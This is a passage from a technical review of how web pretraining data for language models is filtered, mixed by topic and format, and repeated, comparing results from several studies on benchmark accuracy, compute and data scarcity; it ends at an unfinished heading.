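The best predicted mixtures for MMLU and HellaSwag were very different. Science and technology makes up 4.1% of the crawl, but it made up 26.3% of the mixture for MMLU and 2.3% of the mixture for HellaSwag. Tutorials make up 3.6% of the crawl, and they made up 5.3% of the MMLU mixture and 20.2% of the HellaSwag mixture. A mixture aimed at both benchmarks had large shares of both, with 25.5% science and technology and 20.3% tutorials.

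Wettig and colleagues multiplied the topic weights by the format weights to avoid searching over all 576 pairs of topic and format. With science at 25.5% and academic writing at 16.9%, this assigns 4.3% of the training set, or 1.3 billion tokens, to academic writing about science. If topic and format were independent, the crawl would hold only about 0.2 billion tokens of such pages. When a pair runs short, the method takes every available page and draws more from everything else.

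Each search took about 360 hours on H100 chips, and training one of the final models took 183, so the topic and format searches together took about as much compute as four final models. That would be a small fraction of the compute for a large training run, but the mixture would have to still work well at that scale, which Wettig and colleagues call uncertain.

### Mixing, filtering and both together

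The table gives accuracy on nine question-answering and common-sense tasks for models with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | Other seven tasks | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 30.3 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 51.6 |
| Topic mixture | 31.4 | 56.2 | 56.6 | 53.7 |
| Format mixture | 31.7 | 60.9 | 55.4 | 53.4 |
| Topic and format mixture | 32.7 | 60.1 | 57.0 | 54.6 |
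| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter with mixture | 34.2 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 56.2 |
| DCLM classifier | 33.4 | 59.0 | 57.6 | 55.1 |
| DCLM classifier with mixture | 33.8 | 63.1 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Reweighting topics and formats did as well as the FineWeb-Edu filter, even with pages chosen at random within each domain. It scored half a point lower than the DCLM classifier.

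To combine a filter with a mixture, Wettig and colleagues used the mixture to set a token quota for each domain and then filled each quota with the domain's highest-scoring pages. This gives each domain its own quality threshold, so home-improvement pages are compared only with pages of the same kind. Estimated from topic shares alone, FineWeb-Edu's single threshold keeps about 58% of the science pages and 8% of those on home and hobbies, while the quotas keep about 93% and 28%. But because the combined recipe takes nearly all the science in the pool, the classifier's scores have little effect on which science pages are kept, and any benefit from the scores must come mostly from other subjects.

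#### Did tuning on two tasks inflate the results?

Wettig and colleagues tuned the mixtures on two of the nine tasks in the average, though on separate questions. This could have inflated the gain from mixing, but it seems not to have done so for the mixture alone, which gained 2.5 points on average on the two tuned tasks and 3.2 on the other seven. The largest gains were on ARC and OpenBookQA, whose school science questions resemble parts of MMLU, so the evidence that the mixture transfers to different kinds of task is weaker than the average suggests. Accuracy fell slightly on Social IQa, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations.

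The concern is more serious for the gain on top of the DCLM classifier. Nearly half of that gain came from HellaSwag, and the gain on the seven untuned tasks was only 0.7 points. The gain on those tasks was a more convincing 1.6 points for FineWeb-Edu.

The filters also scored higher than the mixture on CORE. The baseline scored 26.1, the mixture 28.2, FineWeb-Edu 29.1 and the DCLM classifier 29.4. Adding the mixture raised the two filters' scores to 29.8 and 30.2, but gains this small could be chance at this scale. The choice of tasks also affects the filters' gains. Wettig and colleagues dropped a tenth task, BoolQ, as unreliable after the baseline scored 63.8% on it and the DCLM classifier's data 54.4%. Including it would have cut the classifier's average gain from 3.5 points to 2.2.

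### Copying a filter's proportions without its choices

Wettig and colleagues measured the domain shares in each filtered set to find out how much of each filter's gain came from its implicit mixture. The table shows some of these shares beside the tuned mixture.

| Domain | Crawl | Tuned mixture | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 25.5% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
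| Entertainment | 8.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Games | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 10.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 6.2% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 20.3% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 6.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter changes the mix of topics much more than the DCLM classifier does. It nearly quadruples the share of science and cuts entertainment and games to a fifth of their original share. The DCLM classifier doubles the share of science but also raises the share of games and comment sections, as might be expected given that it was trained partly on Reddit answers.

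They then trained models on each implicit mixture, drawing documents at random within each domain. Any gain over the baseline comes from the domain proportions, because the filter did not select the individual documents.

| Average over nine tasks | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Filter's topic shares only | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Filter's format shares only | 52.5 | 52.0 |
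| Filter's topic and format shares | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| The filter itself | 54.2 | 55.1 |

The proportions alone recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain and 73% of its gain on MMLU. For the DCLM classifier, the figures were 35% and 56%. Most of FineWeb-Edu's gain on these tests therefore comes from selecting more science, health and encyclopaedia-style pages. The DCLM classifier gets most of its average gain by choosing among pages with the same topic and format.

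The percentages are approximate because the gains are small and each comes from one model. An error of half a point in one score would move FineWeb-Edu's 84% by about 19 percentage points and the DCLM classifier's 35% by about 14. Errors of that size would not close the gap between the two filters.

Other work supports the contrast. Penedo and colleagues compared samples of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and found that the educational classifier heavily favoured topics such as teaching and history and cut back business, entertainment and travel. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a study of web filtering, took the thousand websites that contributed most to each classifier's selection from one crawl and found only 368 in common. *SmolLM2* (2025), the report on a family of small language models, trained models on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM's data. FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA,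 and DCLM's data did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

#### Does FineWeb-Edu's filter only sort by topic?

The combined experiments apply both classifiers under the same tuned mixture, so they allow a second measurement of how useful FineWeb-Edu's scores are within a domain. The 84% figure alone might suggest that they are of little use there.

| Domain shares | Random pages | Highest-scoring pages | Gain from choosing pages |
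|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's own | 53.8 | 54.2 | +0.4 |
| Tuned mixture, FineWeb-Edu scores | 54.6 | 56.2 | +1.6 |
| DCLM classifier's own | 52.8 | 55.1 | +2.3 |
| Tuned mixture, DCLM scores | 54.6 | 56.1 | +1.5 |

Under the tuned mixture, choosing pages by score helped about equally with either classifier. The share of a filter's gain that comes from mixing therefore depends on the starting mixture. FineWeb-Edu's scores do identify better pages within a domain, but the topic mix it produces seems to hide some of that benefit. That mix contains little of the everyday material that HellaSwag tests, and the model trained on it scored below the unfiltered baseline on that benchmark.

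The classifier's scores also depend on more than topic. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz got higher scores in all 26 topics they tested by rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia. This fits the fourfold rise in knowledge articles that Wettig and colleagues measured.

Choosing pages also distorts the data more than reweighting does. Wettig and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, on held-out text from the baseline crawl. Perplexity was 12.1 for the baseline model, 14.7 for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's filtered pages, and 12.9 for the model trained on data reweighted to match that filter's proportions. Reweighting gave most of the benchmark gain with less than a third of the rise in perplexity, so a developer who also cares about predicting ordinary web text might prefer it to the filter.

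### When topic weights achieved much less

Topic mixing had a smaller effect in another comparison. *QuaDMix* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorted RefinedWeb into 26 topics and trained models with 530 million parameters for 500 billion tokens. Average scores over nine tasks were 32.3 for random text, 33.6 for a mixture tuned over topics, 36.7 for the DCLM classifier and 37.4 for the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Topic mixing therefore gained only a quarter to a third as much over random text as the filters did. *Topic Over Source* (2025) also found gains of about one point from topic mixing, though topic mixing consistently beat reweighting by source. Its best recipe was to cut back an over-represented entertainment topic.

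Mixing may have done better in WebOrganizer for two reasons. Wettig's experiments used format labels, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues did not have, and formats provided almost as much gain as topics. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also filtered more strictly, keeping the top 5% of the text where Wettig kept 15%, so their classifiers could be more selective within each topic.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also tested a version of per-domain thresholds that gives every topic its own cut-off and its own way of combining three classifiers (FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and AskLLM). They tuned all of these settings together with 3,000 proxy runs. The method scored 39.0, against 37.4 for the best single filter. Most of that gain seems to come from combining the classifiers. When they repeated the tuning with one classifier at a time, the per-topic settings scored 37.4 with FineWeb-Edu, the same as the plain filter. With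 DCLM they scored 37.3, against 36.7 for the plain filter, and with AskLLM 35.2 against 35.5.

This is hard to reconcile with the gains of one and two points that Wettig and colleagues got from similar thresholds. Part of the reason may be that Liu, Zhou and colleagues tuned this version on chat-style answers rather than benchmark questions. Per-domain thresholds look promising, but the evidence for them comes from a few small models.

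### A pipeline that separates the two steps

If some filters change the topic mix a lot and others only a little, a developer might clean a crawl without changing its topics and then reweight it deliberately. *CuraWeb*, a web corpus of two trillion tokens from the Chinese company Meituan, follows roughly this plan. Its builders labelled every page with one of 26 topics before cleaning and tracked the spread of topics by its entropy:

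H = −Σ β_k log₂ β_k

Entropy is highest, at 4.70 bits, when all 26 topics have equal shares, and it falls as the data concentrates in a few topics. 2^H, where H is the entropy, is the number of equal-sized topics that would give the same value.

| Stage | Topic entropy (bits) | Equivalent equal topics | Science, technology, engineering and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rules | 4.419 | 21.4 | 19.7% |
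| Model that scores writing quality | 4.428 | 21.5 | 20.4% |
| Removal of near-copies | 4.427 | 21.5 | 25.1% |
| Removal of pages with similar meaning | 4.417 | 21.4 | 19.5% |
| Filter on the value of the content | 4.330 | 20.1 | 30.5% |
| Final weighted sampling | 4.295 | 19.6 | 33.6% |

By the same measure, FineWeb-Edu has an entropy of 3.733 bits, equivalent to about 13 equal topics, and DCLM's data has 4.308.

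The first four steps barely changed the spread of topics. To limit such changes, the builders loosened rules that would have rejected pages full of formulas and exempted pages labelled as maths, science or code from the rules altogether, which is a crude form of per-domain threshold. Entropy can hide changes in individual topics, though. The science and maths share rose by five points when near-copies were removed and fell back at the next step, while entropy hardly moved.

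The final step then samples documents by a weight that is 60% a score for the value of their content and 40% a score for their difference from other documents, so the topic shares result from these weights and are not set directly. Although the builders attribute most of the loss of entropy to this sampling, about 70% of it came from the filter just before, which drops pages that score low on knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning.

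This suggests that a filter's effect on the topic mix depends on what its score measures. A test for broken sentences or garbled text removes bad pages from every subject at similar rates, although CuraWeb's version removed pages on games and online communities at higher rates. A test for knowledge or educational value favours some subjects by design.

Models with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of CuraWeb averaged 48.1% over ten tasks, compared with 46.3% for DCLM's data and 44.3% for FineWeb-Edu. These corpora differ in cleaning, deduplication and scoring as well as topics, so we can't attribute the lead to the reweighting alone. But performance dropped visibly when the builders replaced the final weighted sampling with uniform sampling.

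### How far the distinction holds inside one crawl

When documents are sorted into 576 combinations of topic and format, most of FineWeb-Edu's gain counts as mixing, but less than half of the DCLM classifier's does. If the labels also covered reading level or clarity, more of the DCLM classifier's gain would count as mixing. If every document were its own domain, a case Xu and colleagues consider, all of it would.

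Some filters are hard to classify as either filtering or mixing. The timeliness filter that Varshney and colleagues used scores each page separately, but 84% of the pages in their most durable class are reference or educational material, and 89% of those in the most time-sensitive class are news, so the filter has much the same effect as giving news less weight. Their filter for pages that apply in any culture improved maths and coding but slightly raised the loss on MMLU, which they attribute to the removal of pages on law, social science and regional history. A developer who thinks of such a rule purely as a quality filter may not notice that it also removes pages on particular subjects.

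Topic weights can restore a subject that a classifier scores too low, as the tuned mixture did for the everyday material in HellaSwag, but they can't separate a careful page from a careless one on the same subject. Wettig and colleagues give misspellings and factual errors as examples of what their labels miss. Both approaches also draw on the same finite supply of pages, and the tuned mixture had already used over nine tenths of the science in the pool.

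## Does more compute change how much should be filtered out?

A filter's threshold determines both the quality and the amount of the text left. If a pool holds P tokens and the filter keeps a share r of them, a run with a token budget of D reads the remaining text D / (r × P) times. DCLM's pools hold 57 tokens for every training token, so even a very strict filter causes no repetition. Developers who train for longer on the same crawl must either repeat the strictly filtered pages or lower the threshold and add worse pages that the model has not seen. Which is better depends on how quickly a good page loses value when repeated and how much worse the next pages in the ranking are.

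Gao blamed the harm from strict filtering on flaws in the filter's score, but even a perfect score can leave too little text.

### What a repeated token is worth

The usual rule of thumb is that a model can train on the same data about four times with little harm to its performance. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by training more than 400 models, most of them on subsets of C4. In one comparison, models with 8.7 billion parameters each trained on a total of 178 billion tokens. Training four times on 44 billion tokens gave a loss only 0.5% higher than training once on 178 billion different tokens.

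They then fitted a formula that converts repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1) / R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.

| Passes over U distinct tokens | Worth this many fresh tokens | Share of the tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 93% |
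| 10 | 7.8 × U | 78% |
| 16 | 10.5 × U | 66% |
| No limit | 16 × U | 0% |

By this formula, training for ten passes on a filtered tenth of a pool beats one pass over the whole pool if the kept pages are more than about 1.3 times as useful per token as the average page. A good filter can easily meet that threshold on a raw crawl.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested filtering, with 4.2-billion-parameter models and a budget of 84 billion tokens. They started from 178 billion tokens of C4 and kept the quarter that a small model trained on Wikipedia predicted most easily. The models read that quarter almost twice and did better on 19 language tasks. Removing near-copies left 21 billion tokens, which the models read four times, and it did not help. They advised reserving filtering for noisy datasets. C4 had already been through several cleaning rules, so these results are weak evidence about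 a raw crawl.

More recent measurements are less favourable to repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on Common Crawl text for 1 to 16 passes. They also trained each model size on different amounts of fresh text to find how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. After eight passes, the average repeated token was worth nothing in runs with 5 training tokens per parameter and about 0.65 fresh tokens in runs with 300.

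The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300. Under Muennighoff's formula, this happens after about 25 passes. One reason for the difference is that the formula doesn't allow for repetition doing harm. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the model ended with a higher loss than after a single pass over the same text. They also trained without weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step and discourages memorisation, so their results probably overstate the damage under a well-tuned recipe.

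They found that a single quantity predicts the loss that repetition adds, compared with reading fresh text for the same number of tokens:

z = (R − 1) × N / U

Repeating data adds a loss of about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is the number of passes after the first divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter. Suppose a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. With four passes, it sees 5 distinct tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5 = 0.6 and the added loss is about 0.01. With ten passes, it sees 2 distinct tokens per parameter, so z is 9/2 = 4.5 and the added loss is about 0.10.

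How well large models tolerate repetition depends on whether the amount of text grows with the model, which explains why earlier studies disagreed. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes over the data fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number stayed near 4. Strictly filtering a fixed pool is like the first experiment, because the amount of text stays the same while models grow.

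The effect of repetition also depends on the order and type of text. Training on each block of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats over separate passes. Repetition raised the loss more for code than for prose. After 16 passes, the loss of a small model trained on GitHub was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss of one trained on books had not risen.

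### An early warning from image-text data

A filter's advantage can disappear as training gets longer. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this with CLIP models in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. They started with a DATACOMP pool of 128 million image-caption pairs and used a filter modelled on LAION's to keep the 10% of pairs whose images and captions matched best.

After 128 million training samples, the model trained on filtered pairs was 7.5 percentage points more accurate on average across 18 tasks than the model trained on the whole pool. After about 450 million samples, the model trained on the whole pool was more accurate. By then, the filtered-data model had trained on each of its pairs about 35 times, compared with about three and a half times for the whole-pool model.

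The best threshold moved in the same way. With another matching score, keeping the top 10–20% worked best for runs of 32 million samples and keeping the top 40% worked worst. At 640 million samples, the order was reversed.

Goyal and colleagues turned this into a method for choosing the threshold. They sort the pool into tiers by quality and estimate each tier's initial usefulness and the number of repeats after which that usefulness halves. They use these estimates to predict how accurate a model trained on any combination of tiers would be, without training it. The predictions can help developers decide when to add data from the second-best tier instead of repeating the best tier again.

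The crossover may not occur at 450 million samples in larger pools. CLIP learns by comparing images with captions from other pairs, so ten times as many pairs allow a hundred times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues note that this could delay the crossover considerably. Language models do not learn from such comparisons, and few are trained for 35 passes over their data.

### A looser filter without any repetition

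When the model never reads a page twice, the best threshold for text also loosens as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, showed this with benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), a filter that looks for pages resembling benchmark questions. An embedding model turns 10 million web pages and practice questions from ten benchmarks into vectors that represent their meaning. BETR ranks the pages by their similarity to each question and scores each page by its best rank for any question. A fastText classifier then learns to separate the top 10% of pages from the rest and scores the full pool.

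The researchers kept 3%, 10%, 30% or all of the tokens in Nemotron-CC, a web dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are pages that a language model rewrote. For each version, they trained 53 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and fitted curves that predict accuracy at any compute budget. Keeping 3% was best below about 10²¹ training operations, 10% was best around 10²², and 30% was best beyond 10²³. They summarise the trend, with C as the number of training operations, as

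best retention rate (in %) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

They repeated this on DCLM's version of RefinedWeb, which is 24 trillion tokens of crawl text that has passed the heuristic rules. The best rate rose more slowly, as 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14 percent, and was about 10% at 10²³ operations.

A tenfold rise in compute multiplies the best retention rate by 10^0.25, or about 1.8, on Nemotron-CC and by 10^0.14, or about 1.4, on the RefinedWeb pool. If keeping the top 10% is best now, a developer with ten times the compute should keep about 18% and 14%, respectively. Raising the best retention rate tenfold would take 10,000 times the compute on Nemotron-CC and over 10 million times on the RefinedWeb pool.

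The two pools probably differ because the pages just below the filtering threshold are better in Nemotron-CC than in the RefinedWeb pool. Without any quality filter, 7-billion-parameter models averaged 59.5% on the ten benchmarks when trained on Nemotron-CC and 56.0% when trained on the RefinedWeb pool. If the average page is better, loosening the filter dilutes the good pages less.

Model size seems to drive most of the change. When the researchers fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only lengthened training, the best retention rate on Nemotron-CC rose as the token budget to the power of 0.13. It moved from 3% to 10% but did not reach 30% anywhere below 10²⁴ operations. The researchers attribute the effect of model size to small models needing selective data, while larger ones can learn from noisier but more varied text.

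The largest models in these fits used about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the rates at 10²³ are already extrapolations. Extending the formulas much further gives odd results. The best rate would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations on Nemotron-CC, which is less than the largest runs already use, but only at about 10³⁰ on the RefinedWeb pool. The researchers say a different type of curve may fit better as the rate approaches 100%.

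Their measured results at a larger scale are more reliable, and they also show that filtering helps less as training gets longer. The table gives the average accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models over the ten benchmarks.

| Training data, from the RefinedWeb pool | 140B tokens | 1.4T tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 56.0 | 63.3 |
| Top 10% by DCLM's classifier | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| Top 10% by BETR | 62.3 | 66.5 |

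The lead of DCLM's classifier over unfiltered text fell from 5.0 points to 1.5, and BETR's lead fell from 6.3 to 3.2. Part of the decline may be because points get harder to gain as accuracy rises. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since ten repeats of one of the shorter runs had a standard deviation of 0.24 points.

The best filtering rate also depends on which tests are used. BETR's filter targeted the same ten benchmarks used to judge the results, although with separate questions. On 39 other tasks, the 1.4-trillion-token model trained on BETR's selection scored 44.2, the same as the model trained on unfiltered text, while the model trained on text selected by DCLM's classifier scored 46.3. A developer who cares about a wide range of abilities may want to loosen a narrowly targeted filter sooner than the formulas suggest.

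#### When the pool runs short

Both formulas assume that the pool is large enough for the model to train on each page only once. This is reasonable at 10²³ operations. The best models in these experiments had 10 to 12 training tokens per parameter, which at that budget means about 430 billion training tokens, well below the 1.9 trillion in 30% of Nemotron-CC. The assumption fails for production models. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is 630 billion tokens, so a run of 15 trillion tokens would use each page about 24 times.

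Suppose a developer with a fixed pool of text gets ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between model size and token budget, so that each grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. To keep the number of passes over the data the same, the developer needs about 3.2 times as much filtered text, so the retention rate has to rise by the same factor.

| Situation | Retention rate grows as | Ten times the compute | A thousand times the compute |
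|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb pool, no repetition | C^0.14 | ×1.4 | ×2.6 |
| Nemotron-CC, no repetition | C^0.25 | ×1.8 | ×5.6 |
| Fixed pool, same number of passes | C^0.5 | ×3.2 | ×32 |

The last row is calculated and is not a measured optimum. A developer could loosen the filter more slowly and make more passes over the data, and there is some evidence that this works well.

### Ten passes over the best tenth

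*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared strict filtering plus repetition with looser filtering and no repetition. DCLM-Baseline is roughly the top tenth of RefinedWeb, as scored by DCLM's classifier, so one pass over a RefinedWeb sample provides as many training tokens as ten passes over its best tenth.

Training for ten passes over the strictly filtered text gave the best results at every compute budget tested, but only after the weight decay was increased. The table shows the effect of weight decay on the CORE scores of 12.6-billion-parameter models trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline text.

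| Passes | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Reducing the distinct text to a tenth lowered scores by 6.1 points with default weight decay and by 2.4 points with doubled weight decay. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay by roughly the square root of the number of passes. They also found that models with more training tokens per parameter could repeat the strict dataset more often before doing worse than models trained on one pass over RefinedWeb. Later measurements by Chai and Xiong agree with this.

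The comparison includes only one pass over RefinedWeb, though. Fang and colleagues expect that if text were much scarcer than compute, a couple of passes over RefinedWeb would beat very many passes over DCLM-Baseline. Their result shows that ten passes over well-filtered data are not too many, but not where the limit is.

The near-copies left in DCLM-Baseline make the problem worse at full scale. They make up 33% of the version built from the benchmark's largest pool, and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. A small random sample contains few near-copies because it rarely includes two from the same group, so ten passes over the full dataset would involve far more repetition than ten passes over a sample.

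Fang and colleagues then tested whether a model should repeat all of its pages equally. They built a 280-billion-token sample that kept the duplicates in their original proportions, and trained 7-billion-parameter models for 138 billion tokens on different selections from it. The sample had so little distinct text that each page had to appear about three times on average. A model that saw every page equally often scored 40.4 on CORE, as did one that saw only the best pages, five times each. A model that saw more copies of better pages, up to five, scored 41.2. When they could choose from all 3.8 trillion tokens, using one copy of each of the best pages worked as well as any scheme that gave better pages more copies.

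The gain of 0.8 points is small enough to be due to chance. But the idea is useful because it replaces the threshold with a gradual scale, much as Xi and colleagues did by giving each document an expected number of copies. As compute grows, a developer can repeat the best pages and add weaker ones once.

### When the whole crawl wins

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, makes the strongest claim about compute and filtering, which is that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The title refers to Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that benefit from more compute eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

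They ask how good a model can get from a given dataset if compute is unlimited. To keep the experiments manageable, they took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's raw pool. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on these samples for progressively longer, tuning the weight decay each time. Most of the comparisons use the smallest sample, to which they applied five filters.

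| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words ("the", "and") | 50.4% | 338M |
| Repeated lines and phrases | 45.3% | 304M |
| English-language classifier | 28.2% | 189M |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 13% | 87M |
| DCLM-Baseline's full pipeline | 2.1% | 14M |

The evaluation metric was the models' average loss on three held-out sets: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic textbook-style articles.

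The unfiltered sample gave the worst model with little compute but the best with the most compute. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually overtook all five filtered versions, and larger models reached the crossover after fewer tokens. For the model with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking them, even with a budget of 100 billion tokens. The lowest loss overall, 3.37, came from training a billion-parameter model on the unfiltered sample, and the loss was still falling as models grew.

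The English filter removed nearly three quarters of the tokens, mostly because the classifier did not recognise them as English. Surprisingly, the large models did better with that text than without it, even though all three test sets are in English.

The comparison with DCLM-Baseline is less fair, because 14 million tokens is very little for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline. The unfiltered sample still gave better results when the models were large enough and trained for long enough.

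#### Adding junk on purpose

If low-quality text is useful, or at least harmless, adding more of it should not hurt a large model. Mohri and colleagues tested two kinds of low-quality text. For the first, they invented 10,000 words, each made of three to eight random letters, and combined them into documents. For the second, they took new pages from the crawl and shuffled the words in each one.

Both kinds hurt the smallest model. The gap closed as the models grew, and for shuffled pages it reversed. At 330 million parameters, models trained on the sample plus shuffled pages overtook models trained on the sample alone after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception was the model trained on eight times as many shuffled tokens as normal ones, which had not caught up by 100 billion tokens but was still improving.

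A page whose words have been shuffled keeps information about which words occur together. If someone shuffles "The capital of France is Paris", the model still sees "France" near "Paris" and can learn that they are connected. Random strings carry no such information. Even so, models trained with random strings nearly matched those trained without them, and adding a small amount, 20%, even helped slightly. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings may discourage overfitting, or that short words separated by spaces look enough like real text to teach the model something.

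Shuffled pages did cause one lasting problem. The model got worse at predicting the first word of a page, because it had no earlier text to show whether the page was shuffled. When the researchers measured the loss on that word alone, the extra data gave no advantage. This matters little in practice, but it shows that a model can ignore junk only when it can recognise it.

#### Why a large model might tolerate junk

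Mohri and colleagues offer a simple theory in which junk competes with useful text for space in the model. They consider a linear model that can represent at most r separate patterns, trained on several kinds of text whose inputs do not overlap. If σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ … measure how much each pattern contributes to the error when the model ignores it, the lowest possible error is

error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

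A model with room for r patterns learns the r largest. Suppose a crawl has three patterns of sizes 9, 4 and 1, and the second is spam. A model with room for two learns the largest pattern and the spam, but misses the useful pattern of size 1. Filtering out the spam lets it learn both useful patterns. A model with room for all three gains nothing from filtering, because it already learns both.

This matches the contrast between small and large models in the experiments. But the theory assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't cover repetition, and it shows only that junk becomes harmless. For unfiltered text to do better than filtered text, as it did, the discarded pages must contain something useful that the remaining pages lack, or must at least reduce overfitting.

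Their second model covers text that is wrong rather than irrelevant. Let p be the share of passages relevant to a question that support the right answer. Let f be the share of wrong passages that a filter keeps, divided by the share of right passages it keeps. Filtering then changes the loss on that question by

improvement = −ln(p + (1 − p) × f)

If 90% of the relevant passages are right, and a filter keeps half of the right ones and a tenth of the wrong ones, f is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the loss falls by 0.08. If a stricter filter keeps 1% of the right passages and 2% of the wrong ones, f is 0.02/0.01 = 2 and the loss rises by 0.10. So a filter helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong passages than of the right ones, and it can't help much where most passages are right.

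To check how common errors are, the researchers searched the crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5-mini compare them with the correct answers. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The other three subjects also had at least ten times as many supporting pages as contradicting ones. The researchers chose subjects such as astronomy and world religions, whose rare keywords made the search easier. Subjects that attract more misinformation, such as diets or vaccines, could have a much higher share of contradicting pages.

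#### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the size of the pool. Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered text with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules. For a model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered sample overtook the filtered one's best result after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten passes over 10 billion. With 80 million parameters, the unfiltered text no longer outperformed the filtered text on the largest sample.

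They extended the trend to DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for DeepSeek V4, and once assuming four passes over the pool. Under both assumptions, the whole pool would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ training operations. They put the largest current runs near 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a figure from a 2025 model card, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The crossover would therefore take about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current runs.

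The two estimates agree on compute but describe very different models. At 10³⁰ operations, four passes over the data imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters, while a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes.

Chai and Xiong's quantity z may explain why the two agree. When a model makes many passes over its text, z is close to N × D / U². Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so z is about C / (6 × U²). It therefore depends on the total compute and the amount of distinct text, and hardly on how the compute is split between parameters and tokens. The table gives z for the filtered text at each of the three crossovers, assuming that training on it uses as many tokens as training on the unfiltered sample.

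| Unfiltered sample | Tokens trained at the crossover | RefinedWeb text in the sample | Passes over that text | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670M | 0.67B | 87M | 8 | 77 |
| 2B | 6B | 260M | 23 | 85 |
| 10B | 100B | 1.3B | 77 | 58 |

The values are similar even though the samples differ in size by a factor of 15. If the filtered text always falls behind once z reaches roughly 60 to 85, the compute at the crossover grows with the square of the pool. RefinedWeb's rules would leave about 31 trillion tokens of the full pool, which puts the crossover at 3 to 5 × 10²⁹ operations, not far from the published estimate. This rough calculation rests on three rounded measurements. The agreement between the two published extrapolations is also weaker support than it seems, since both may reflect the same relationship.

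It also reconciles the Stanford result with that of Fang and colleagues. In their ten-pass test, a model with 12.6 billion parameters was trained on 25 billion distinct tokens, so z was about 4.5, and the strict filter did better. At the Stanford crossovers, z was more than ten times higher. The filters differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but both results are consistent with strict filtering holding up through moderate repetition and failing when the model is very large relative to the amount of text left after filtering.

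#### What could move the crossover

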